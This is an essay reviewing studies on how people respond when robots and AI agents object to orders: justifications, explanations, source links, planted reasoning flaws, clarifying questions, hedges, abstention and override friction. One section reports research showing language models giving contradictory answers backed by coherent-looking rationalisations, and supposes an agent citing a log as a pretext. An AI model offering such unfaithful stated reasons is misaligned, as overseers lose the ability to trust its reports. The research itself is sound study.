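People may accept a machine's objection more easily just because it came with a reason, whether or not the objection is sound. If they check the reason, it can also help them tell sound objections from unsound ones. People who preferred a chatbot's explained refusals to its curt ones may only have found the explained ones less rude.

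### Justifications and blame

Suppose an elderly man falls and asks his care robot to keep quiet about it, but the robot tells his daughter. To justify telling her, rather than just explain it, the robot would have to name the norm it put first, for example that his safety matters more than his privacy.

In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, Phillips and Malle (2025) tested justifications in conflicts where a robot can uphold one norm only by breaking another. Across three experiments with 3,596 people, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored trust in the robot more than explanations did, even when the observer thought the robot had made the wrong choice. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the particular act but still credit it with the ability to make trustworthy decisions in general.

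People judged something a robot had already done, and did not have to decide whether to heed it. The result also has a drawback for oversight, because if a justification can restore trust among people who think the robot chose wrongly, their trust is poor evidence that it chose well.

Justifications don't always have this effect. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, Banks and Koban (2021) had a robot justify morally ambiguous behaviour as helping itself, helping others, or doing what was good, logical or normal. When people saw the robot on video, the justification it gave did not significantly affect their moral judgements or trust. When the robot was in the room, people held it less responsible if it appealed to what was normal, but only when the behaviour concerned liberty and oppression. Appealing to what is good, which also names a value, had no such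 effect. Phillips and Malle replicated their own result, so it is the better supported of the two, but the conflict remains unexplained.

People seem to want moral reasons from a robot that refuses an order. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) studies orders that a robot has two grounds to reject. In one illustration, Alice asks a Pepper robot to bring her Bob's backpack so she can try to guess his laptop password. Helping her would be wrong, and Pepper's arms are too weak to carry a backpack anyway. If Pepper says only that helping would be wrong, Alice may believe that it can carry backpacks. If it says only that its arms are too weak, she may believe that it would otherwise have helped, and look for a stronger robot.

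In the experiment, someone ordered a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup at a woman called Gabbie. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee, so the orders varied in how wrong they were and how hard they were to carry out. Hanson and colleagues conclude from the replies people preferred that a robot should consistently give the moral reason, and should add the practical one only in some contexts. The study measured preferences, but the backpack example shows that completeness also matters for judgement, because someone who learns only one of two grounds will misjudge what it would take to remove the objection.

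### Reasons that people doubt because a machine gives them

The military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* often rejected the robot as a moral authority while agreeing with its argument. One wrote that the robot "does not know moral correctness". Another thought that it probably had good information behind its suggestion, but did not completely trust its moral reasoning. Those who followed its advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better. Yet the cadets moved about as far towards the robot's advice as towards a human's. They could consider the number of deaths without trusting the robot that mentioned it.

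How plausible other reasons seem depends on who gives them. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) had Americans read about a stranger, either a person or a Nao robot, who offered them a cookie left over from a meal with friends. In some versions, the stranger also offered two dollars for eating it. The 292 people in the analysis found the story about friends fairly plausible from a person (5.5 out of 7) but not from a robot (2.8). People who found it less plausible were more likely to suspect bad intentions, trusted the stranger less and were less likely to take the cookie.

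Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but did not vary it, and they asked about it after people had accepted or declined. Some people who had declined may then have looked harder for something wrong with the story. Each extra point of plausibility reportedly made acceptance 7.68 times more likely, but this figure is also hard to interpret, because the same analysis found that the link between plausibility and acceptance differed between the human and the robot.

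The same problem could easily arise when a robot objects to a request instead of offering a cookie. If a robot refuses to lift a box, saying that its back hurts, people may dismiss the refusal along with the story, even if the box really is too heavy. Giving a robot human reasons could therefore keep it from gaining the acceptance its designers wanted.

### When a reason is worth checking

A reason can improve someone's judgement only if they check it, which takes effort. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, summarise an argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people weigh this effort against its benefits. Explanations can stop people from blindly accepting bad advice only if they make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. When checking takes less mental effort than solving the problem from scratch, people rely on the AI less.

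An easy check doesn't help people judge an objection if it gives the same result whether or not the objection is sound. If every objection comes with a fluent paragraph, people can read it quickly but can't tell from it whether the objection is sound.

Suppose a supervisor tells a software agent to delete an old customer database, and the agent refuses. At first it says only that deletion would violate policy. When asked again, it says that the billing service still reads from the database, gives the time of the last read and links to the access log.

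Citing "policy" does very little to help the supervisor judge the objection. They could find the relevant rule, but to learn whether it applies they would have to examine every service that might use the database, as they would have done if the agent had given no reason. An agent that had misread the situation would also have cited policy. The reply with the link narrows the search to one service and one log. A read that morning would give the objection some support, while a last read in March would give the supervisor good grounds to override it.

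Suppose that one in five of the agent's refusals is sound, and that a log shows a recent read in 95% of sound cases and 10% of unsound ones. After finding a recent read, the supervisor can work out the chance that the refusal is sound:

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 0.19 / 0.27 ≈ 70%

If the log shows no recent read, the chance falls to about 1%. The word "policy" leaves the chance at 20%, because the agent would have used that word either way.

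The same figures show how much effort the check is worth. With the losses from the earlier example (10 for overriding a sound objection, 1 for heeding an unsound one), a supervisor who can't tell them apart does best to heed every refusal, for an average loss of 0.80. A supervisor who goes by the log averages 0.2 × 0.05 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.18. Opening the log is worthwhile if the effort counts as a loss of less than 0.62, about three-fifths of the loss from keeping a useless database. It must also take less effort than a full audit, or the supervisor might as well do the audit.

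The reply with the link is only an explanation, because it leaves out the norm that nobody should delete what a live service needs. Naming the norm might win more approval, as in Phillips and Malle's experiments, but the supervisor presumably accepts it already and would still need the log to check whether it applied. A full justification is more useful when people might dispute the norm, because stating the norm lets them reject it without doubting the facts.

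### Written reasons and over-reliance

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Researchers have since found a similar effect in experiments with written reasons from language models.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise credits something specific, such as the student's effort, unlike a bare "good job". GPT-4 gave a verdict on each example, and the researchers arranged for it to be right 80% of the time. In different rounds, people saw no verdict, the verdict alone, or the verdict with written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. The table combines the two groups.

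| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 76.3% | 52.6% | 23.7 |
| Verdict alone | 83.0% | 70.8% | 12.2 |
| Verdict and written reasons | 86.5% | 77.4% | 9.1 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 85.0% | 72.4% | 12.6 |
| Verdict and both | 87.9% | 77.9% | 10.0 |

The top row shows how often people's unaided judgement matched a verdict they had not seen. Seeing the verdict halved the difference between agreement with right and wrong verdicts, and written reasons narrowed it a little more. Written reasons made people follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong (p = 0.004 for each), while highlighting had no significant effect on either. Accuracy was slightly higher with written reasons than with the verdict alone (about 74% against 72%) because right verdicts were four times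 as common as wrong ones, but this gain could be due to chance.

Checking these reasons also took longer than doing the task unaided. People needed about seven seconds per example when they worked alone, and ten to twelve when they had written reasons to read. If the argument about effort is right, reasons that take this long to check should do little to curb over-reliance.

Experience only partly protected the tutors from the AI's errors. When they saw the verdict alone, they misjudged 21% of the examples the AI got right, compared with 13% for the online panel, but they also followed fewer of its wrong verdicts. With written reasons, the two groups no longer differed significantly on either measure, and the tutors followed 75% of the wrong verdicts, up from 66%. However, nobody had committed to a judgement before seeing the AI's, so the study measured reliance on advice rather than how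 people respond when a machine opposes them.

### Sources that people can open

Links did better in an experiment that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 US adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

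| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The negative differences reflect the choice of questions. Fewer than half of a pilot group had answered each one correctly, so wrong answers tended to look more plausible than right ones. Explanations raised agreement with right answers more than with wrong ones, so these figures don't show that explanations made people worse at telling them apart, though Kim and colleagues stress the extra agreement with wrong answers. Sources were the only addition that both raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. Much of that reduction disappeared when an explanation accompanied the sources.

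Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people opened at least one link only about a quarter of the time when they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, those who looked at a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but ignored them. Participants chose whether to look, so those who did may also have been more careful people. People who clicked spent 2.1 minutes on a question, compared with 1.1 for those who didn't.

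A supervisor who could lose a database has more reason to click a link than someone answering trivia for a small payment. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and the rate of clicking was 64%. But links can also persuade people who never open them. Some of Kim's participants said just having sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta because it gave none. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but fabricated ones might have made answers seem just as credible. A sound objection might also have seemed less credible without a link.

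### Flaws that readers miss

People agreed with Theta's wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still agreed most of the time. Three of its twelve explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. The one about Brazil, for example, gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. ChatGPT happened to write these contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

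In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 people saw one picture of a social situation, along with the AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and its step-by-step reasoning. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

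| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement, out of 7 | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest flaw to notice. Readers found no error in 60.6% of the explanations with a missing step and 84.5% of the sound ones. If half of a machine's explanations had a missing step and the rest were sound, an explanation in which a reader found no error would still have a 42% chance of being incomplete (0.606 / (0.606 + 0.845)). If the flaw were a contradiction, the chance would be 27%. Some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating, and incomplete reasoning can still support a correct verdict. But omissions were also the most common flaw in unaltered explanations from six AI models.

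The refusal to delete the database could mislead in the same way. The log may show that the billing service read the database this morning, while the agent fails to mention that the company will shut the service down tonight. Everything the supervisor sees is true, but following the link won't reveal the planned shutdown. An agent could reduce this risk by stating what it had not checked, though none of these experiments tested that.

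Having another model check the reasoning would help only partly. When Park and colleagues gave the same six models this task, the models caught between 30% and 68% of the missing steps. Prompting a model to look specifically for omissions raised its detection rate to 90%, but the model also reported errors in half of the sound explanations.

Tone also affected scrutiny. Readers reported an error in 50% of explanations with hedged wording, such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 41% of those with confident wording, such as "definitely". Tone had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. These averages appear to include explanations with no planted flaw, so some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. However, the drop was largest for missing steps, the flaw readers were already worst at spotting.

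### Reasons that match the listener's values

People can agree with a machine's decision but not its reasons, or the reverse. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the two in a study of 121 people in the United States and Britain. Everyone filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. Someone who put kindness above achievement would have seen replies along these lines:

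- Agreement on decision and reasons: go, because being there shows Maya that you care.
- Agreement on the decision only: go, because turning up will strengthen your reputation.
- Agreement on the reasons only: stay at home, because caring for Maya also means not overextending yourself.

When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision, people picked the one that agreed with their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time. They picked the one that agreed with both 31% of the time, and the one that agreed only with their decision 29% of the time. This suggests that people will listen to a machine that opposes them if it argues from something they care about.

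Participants next chose advisers for new situations, without seeing what the advisers would say. The adviser that agreed only with their reasons was no longer the favourite, and choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards full agreement. Participants chose to have no adviser in 12% of choices when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. The change in preference may have come from the adviser's greater power or from the missing replies, and the study's design can't separate these explanations.

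The study recorded which adviser people would choose, not whether they would follow its advice, despite the word "reliance" in its subtitle. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some people may have agreed with the reply that supposedly opposed them. No adviser disagreed with both a person's preferred decision and their values, so we can't tell whether matching a person's values helps an objection or whether people simply like to hear the other side.

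Such reasons may also fail to improve judgement because they can support either choice. To build the study, the researchers had a language model argue for both choices in every dilemma from each of the competing values, and it succeeded all eight times. A machine that knows what someone cares about can therefore frame an unsound objection in those terms as easily as a sound one. The match may make the person more willing to consider the objection, but it isn't evidence that the objection is right.

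### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A reason can also be true and relevant without being what led the machine to object. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked language models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. The researchers found preliminary evidence that the answers came from a bias towards yes or no and that the arguments were rationalisations.

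Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people can judge a machine's decision by assessing the justification for it on its merits, without knowing what produced the decision. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. They compare this kind of assessment to an American appeals court, where judges ask whether there were legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what truly moved the trial judge.

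This works well for a single refusal, because the log is equally good evidence of whether the billing service needs the database, whatever made the agent refuse. The real cause of the refusal matters more once the supervisor tries to remove the obstacle. Suppose they spend a day moving the billing service to a new database and then repeat the order to delete the old one. If the log entry was a rationalisation, the agent may refuse again and cite something else, and the day's work will not have brought the deletion any closer. By contrast, the reason Briggs and Scheutz's Nao gave for staying put came from the rule that had stopped it, so a promise to catch it was enough to make it walk.

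## Should a machine argue, ask a question or stay silent?

A machine that doubts an order can ask a question, hedge, argue for the other side or say nothing instead of refusing. All of these leave the decision with the person, and most are probably less irritating than a refusal. But people may mistake a question for agreement or silence for approval.

### Questions that imply consent

Suppose someone tells a robot to destroy "the notebook" when there are two on the table, and the robot asks, "Which notebook should I destroy?" Most listeners would conclude that it is willing to destroy one of them, even though it hasn't agreed to. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers ask only for relevant information that they need. A robot that was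 going to refuse in either case wouldn't need the answer, so asking suggests that it won't refuse. A later refusal only partly corrects this impression, because a robot that asks whether to punch Alice or Bob and then refuses to punch Alice still seems willing to punch Bob.

The problem comes from the order in which robots process language. Their software typically asks for clarification when a phrase could refer to more than one thing, before checking whether the action is allowed. A robot with a firm rule against destroying things can therefore sound as if it had no such rule.

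A year earlier, Jackson and Williams had tested how such questions affect people in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*. Their 58 participants, recruited online, watched a video of a Pepper robot in a laboratory where a computer had been running an experiment all night. They rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. Half then saw a person tell the robot to inspect the computer, and the other half saw the person tell it to knock the computer over. In both cases, the robot asked whether it should do this to the computer on the left or the one on the right.

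At first, people thought knocking over a computer was clearly wrong, rating it about 2 on a scale where 7 meant completely permissible. After the second video, both ratings had risen by about one standard deviation more in the group that heard the order to knock it over. Both Bayes factors were above 300, very strong evidence that the groups differed.

The result is weaker evidence that the robot's question caused the difference, because the two groups also heard different orders. As Jackson and Williams acknowledge, hearing someone who evidently worked in the laboratory ask for a computer to be knocked over might by itself have made knocking one over seem more acceptable. They also suggest that viewers may have inferred that the computers were unimportant, which would mean they had changed their minds about the facts rather than about the morality of breaking equipment.

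### Asking only about acceptable options

The method that Jackson and Williams published in 2020 moves the moral check ahead of the question. For each thing the order could mean, the software simulates carrying it out in a copy of the robot's model of the world. It records whether this would involve a forbidden action or state, and whether the robot could do it at all. The robot's reply then depends on how many meanings pass. In their demonstration, the robot may not destroy anything or pick up a fragile vase:

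| Order | Meanings that pass | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the notebook" | Green notebook, red notebook | Asks which one the person means |
| "Get the vase" | Plastic vase | Announces that it assumes the plastic vase, explains that the fragile one is forbidden, and starts |
| "Destroy the notebook" | None | Says that it cannot destroy either one, and why |

When only one meaning passes, the robot assumes the person meant it. This saves time, but the robot may fetch the wrong thing if the person meant a third vase that it can't see. If the robot announces its assumption, the person has a chance to stop it. The method also becomes impractical for very vague orders, such as "Take the thing to the place", which could have hundreds of meanings to simulate.

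To evaluate the method, Jackson and Williams showed 80 people one of two videos. In both, someone alone in an office decided they deserved a bonus and asked the robot Pepper to steal the cash box. With the old software, Pepper asked whether they meant the green box or the red one. With the new software, it said it could not steal either because stealing was forbidden. People who saw the refusal thought it less permissible for the robot to comply (Bayes factor 18.7) and were much more inclined to think the robot considered it wrong (Bayes factor about 12,900). They also rated the robot as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate.

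Both groups heard the same request this time, so the robot's reply must account for the difference. But nobody rated the theft before the video, and no group saw the request without a reply, so it is unclear whether the question made stealing seem more acceptable or the refusal made it seem less so.

By contrast, the robot's tone made no meaningful difference to people's moral judgement in the wallet experiment, where neither the rebuke nor the mild question suggested that the robot would comply. People's judgement may depend much more on whether the robot seems willing to comply than on how sharply it objects. However, all of these participants watched someone else make a request, so it is unknown whether a badly chosen question would make people more likely to go through with a bad order of their own.

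### What people check after answering a question

Clarifying questions can also reduce scrutiny when the request is harmless. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a chatbot for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Each request came with strict requirements, such as having the lock installed within a week. For half the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and then followed those preferences in its recommendation. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

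| | Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | Accepted faulty ones unchanged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions first | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Two questions first | 76% | 52% | 24 |

The questions increased acceptance of good and bad recommendations by about the same amount. People who had answered questions also spent less time reading each recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 for those who had not. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations they received fitted their preferences better. But they pointed out the broken requirement in only 23% of cases when it concerned a topic the chatbot had asked about, compared with 37% when it did not. Someone who sees that the chatbot remembered their wish to install the lock themselves may assume that it also remembered the deadline.

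A machine that has noticed a conflict should therefore state it in the question. If no lock that people can install themselves will arrive in time, the chatbot could say so and ask whether to book an installer or extend the deadline. Asking only about installation would make the person less likely to notice the problem. This experiment did not test questions that disclose a conflict, so we don't yet know how well they work.

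### Questions and hedges as objections

An objection can also be a question. The agent that refused to delete a customer database could have explained that the billing service still needed it, or asked, "What will the billing service read from once this is gone?" To answer, the supervisor has to work through the consequence. Danry and colleagues found in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023) that people judged the logic of claims more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it stated them. Zheng and colleagues cite this as evidence that such questions can help people detect flawed claims. They distinguish these from questions about preferences, which come before an answer and don't prompt anyone to examine it.

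These questions should help most when the person can answer them. A supervisor who knows that billing moved to a new database last week can dismiss the agent's question at once. A supervisor who doesn't know about the move may take the question as a sign of a problem and defer to an agent whose information is out of date.

The effect of hedges on reliance is better documented. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered factual questions, some of them with help from a language model. When the model hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...")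 had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

Small changes in wording can have large effects on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Even "I'm pretty sure" and "I'm pretty certain", which most people would treat as synonyms, had rates of 52% and 80%. However, hedging had no detectable effect on agreement in the 2025 experiment with flawed moral reasoning.

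Kim and colleagues studied a model that hedged its own answers. When a machine opposes someone's plan, a hedge can make the objection mild, as in "I'm not sure you should delete this", or warn that a definite objection may be unreliable, as in "I may be wrong, but deleting this will break billing". The warning presumably makes people readier to override the objection, which helps only if the machine hedges its unsound objections more than its sound ones. A machine that hedged everything out of politeness would lead people to dismiss good objections along with bad ones.

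### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a group's preferred choice. The aim is to prevent groupthink, in which the wish for agreement stops people from considering alternatives. Sincere dissent, by contrast, comes from someone who thinks the group is wrong. A machine's objection counts as sincere here if the machine raises it only when its own assessment goes against the decision, whether or not the machine has beliefs in any deeper sense.

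The distinction affects how much people can learn from the fact that an objection was made. Suppose that a group's first choice is wrong 30% of the time. A devil's advocate that always objects leaves the chance at 30%, so the group can learn only from its arguments. Now suppose another machine objects to 80% of wrong choices and 20% of right ones. Once it has objected, the chance that the group is wrong is

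(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

This group has reason to look again before it has even read the argument.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) cites research showing that people playing devil's advocate struggle to argue for positions they don't hold, and that colleagues may dislike or isolate them for trying. A language model has no standing in the group to lose. The paper also reports that Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave groups working on risk predictions a devil's advocate based on a language model, and that it could improve the groups' decisions under the right conditions.

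Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested AI counterarguments in groups with unequal power. They put 48 people in South Korea into 12 groups, each with three seniors and one junior, to choose a new team leader or a contractor by text chat. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, and the seniors could supposedly decide whether the junior received a bonus. In one of each group's two discussions, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. Satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.3 to 5.9 out of seven, and satisfaction with the process from 5.1 to 5.6. Psychological safety, meaning how safe people felt disagreeing, did not change significantly. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment could not show whether the groups chose better.

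A larger study added a way for the junior to dissent through the AI. In *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), Lee and colleagues had proposed that an AI could rephrase a junior's private messages and post them as its own, which they expected to make juniors feel safer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested the idea with 96 people in 24 groups. All the groups had one discussion without AI. In the other, half had an AI that posted only its own counterarguments, and half had one that mixed these with the junior's relayed messages. The seniors did not know about the private channel. These are the juniors' average ratings, out of seven:

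| | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Having the AI relay juniors' opinions was supposed to protect them, but they felt less safe and more marginalised with it. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors lost nothing personally when seniors ignored the AI's own counterarguments, and some were glad not to be the only one disagreeing. But when seniors ignored a relayed message, the junior who wrote it knew that the ignored opinion was their own. A language model can argue against a group without being socially penalised, but the group can dismiss its arguments just as easily.

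Mixing the messages also meant that even seniors who wanted to take the junior seriously could not distinguish a colleague's sincere objection from one that the software produced on schedule. Labelling the relayed messages as human would have helped, but in a group with one junior it would also have revealed who wrote them.

Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI. The 2025 and 2026 papers report the same average (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15) for juniors' psychological safety with AI counterarguments, so the later study probably includes the earlier groups, and its half without the relay may not be new evidence. Greater satisfaction also did not mean greater influence, because final decisions still matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time.

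### Sustained conflict with designers

Han and Martelaro gave their AI a more aggressive role. They asked 45 design students to redesign a city website where residents report potholes and graffiti. After writing a first draft, 15 students reflected alone, 15 followed written guidance on how different groups might object, and 15 received such objections from an AI. The AI posted four challenges in a deliberately adversarial tone, let the student label or discard them, and then posted four more. All the students then revised their drafts.

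| | Reflection alone | Written guidance | AI opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| New ideas added | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (out of 7) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

The AI opponent clearly led students to reconsider more than reflection alone did. One student had planned to merge duplicate reports automatically. The AI objected that residents might feel the city had discarded their effort, and the student changed the design to add the residents' names to the existing report. Another student deleted two features after the AI warned that they would turn the site into a popularity contest.

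It is less clear that students needed an opponent. Those given written guidance edited almost as many ideas as those given the AI's objections and reported just as much reconsideration, and none of the differences in the table between the two groups was statistically significant. The guidance seemed to leave some people stuck. Three of the 15 neither added nor revised anything, and one said it would take a day or two to work out what the conflicts were. The AI's objections were more specific, which may have made them easier to act on.

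Students labelled about half of the AI's challenges useful and a quarter not useful. They could also mark ideas they did not want it to challenge, and 11 of the 15 did. Several protected their plans to use AI or a chatbot. This control makes an argumentative machine more bearable, but it lets people exempt the assumptions they are most attached to, which may be the ones that most need a challenge.

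Nobody assessed whether the revised designs were better, so an edit could have been an improvement or an unnecessary concession. Some students felt more confident because their ideas had survived the AI's criticism. Han and Martelaro warn against giving this confidence too much weight, since the AI invented its objections and they did not show how many residents shared them.

### Staying silent on some cases

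A machine that abstains on some cases instead of arguing about everything gives people less to evaluate, which might make them more willing to consider its remaining objections. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 455 people, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*.

Participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each time, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could change their answer. Two options in every decision were equally good and the others clearly worse, and the AI only recommended good ones. One group received advice every time. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. This group had read in the instructions that the AI would give advice only when its input was likely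 to help. Because the silences were random, the advice this group did receive was no better than the other group's.

On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended something other than what the person had chosen, so these responses count as disagreements. Wolczynski and colleagues compared the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest with everyone else:

| | Advice every time | Silent twice |
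|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who switched to the AI's choice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who switched | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden, experts (out of 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden, others (out of 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The silences raised acceptance by 15 percentage points among self-rated experts. They lowered it by five points among the others, but that drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant (p = 0.016 with controls). People's ratings of their own skill predicted how they responded to the silences, but the accuracy of their first answers did not.

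Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of the AI's advice was similar in both conditions before the first silence (61% and 57%). Afterwards it was 67% among those who had experienced a silence and 41% among those who kept receiving advice. The silences seem to have prevented a decline more than they raised acceptance. Experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations did not rise detectably, so the silences did not work by making the AI seem more careful. This fits the earlier finding that people who saw a chatbot decline some questions judged its other answers no more accurate.

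Wolczynski and colleagues propose that experts tire of reconciling each recommendation with their own opinion, and that silence gives them a rest. Experts did report less burden, but the estimated effect through burden was only 2.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 6.2), about 15% of the total increase. The researchers report almost no remaining direct effect, but their model assumed that this effect was the same for experts and others, so an average close to zero could hide opposite responses in the two groups. People also rated the burden only after making their decisions.

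Another explanation is that the advice was unhelpful on the two decisions where silence replaced it. On those decisions, the AI in the other group recommended switching to the alternative good option even if the person had already chosen well. Experts may have lost patience with these pointless corrections. Those who encountered more disagreements were no less likely to give way later, which counts against this explanation, but there were too few experts to rule it out.

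The accuracy results are exploratory. Relative to their effect on other people, the silences improved the experts' final answers on the last two decisions (p = 0.036). The increase in acceptance also looked larger when an expert's first answer was wrong than when it was right, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference. Since the AI never gave bad advice, the experiment can't show whether silence would make experts better at rejecting it. If silence only made them more receptive, they would also follow a mistaken AI more often.

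These results also leave out the harm done by the silences, which withheld good advice. By a rough calculation, if the AI stays silent on a quarter of decisions, as it did here, and experts accept 67% of its corrections on the rest, it fixes about 50% of their mistakes (0.75 × 67%), compared with 41% for an AI that always advises. The advantage disappears once the AI is silent on more than about 38% of decisions. This assumes that the effect lasts beyond a 15-minute session and does not depend on how often the AI is silent. For people who don't consider themselves experts, random silence only removes useful advice. A real system could do better by staying silent when its advice is most likely to be wrong.

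These participants always knew when the AI was abstaining because they saw a message about it. An agent that carries out an order without comment gives no such signal. If it deletes the old database and reports nothing, the supervisor can't tell whether it checked for services that still used the database.

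## How hard should it be to override a machine's objection?

A software agent that objects to deleting a database can state its concern and delete the database anyway, wait for the supervisor to click "continue", or wait until a second person agrees. The objection could be worded identically in all three cases, but overriding it would take very different amounts of effort. Hospitals, web browsers and programming tools log how people respond to such objections in everyday use, so there is much more evidence on how the difficulty of overriding an objection affects people than on the effects of politeness or tone.

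### Degrees of force

| Form | What the person must do to go ahead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | A comment beside a line of code |
| Soft stop | Dismiss the warning | A browser's warning about a website |
| Soft stop with a reason | Type a reason or pick one from a list | An alert about an unusual dose |
| Escalation | Consult a second person | A required call to the pharmacy |
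| Hard stop | Nothing works except changing the order | A blocked prescription |

Hospitals use these terms inconsistently. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* counts a required call to a pharmacist as a hard stop, while *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term for any alert a prescriber has to answer.

The prescription-review software at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai uses several levels of objection, some harder to override than others. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the 123,914 prescriptions it flagged in 2024 in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*.

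| What the alert required | Flagged prescriptions | Not issued |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| A revised prescription or a documented reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| A revised prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

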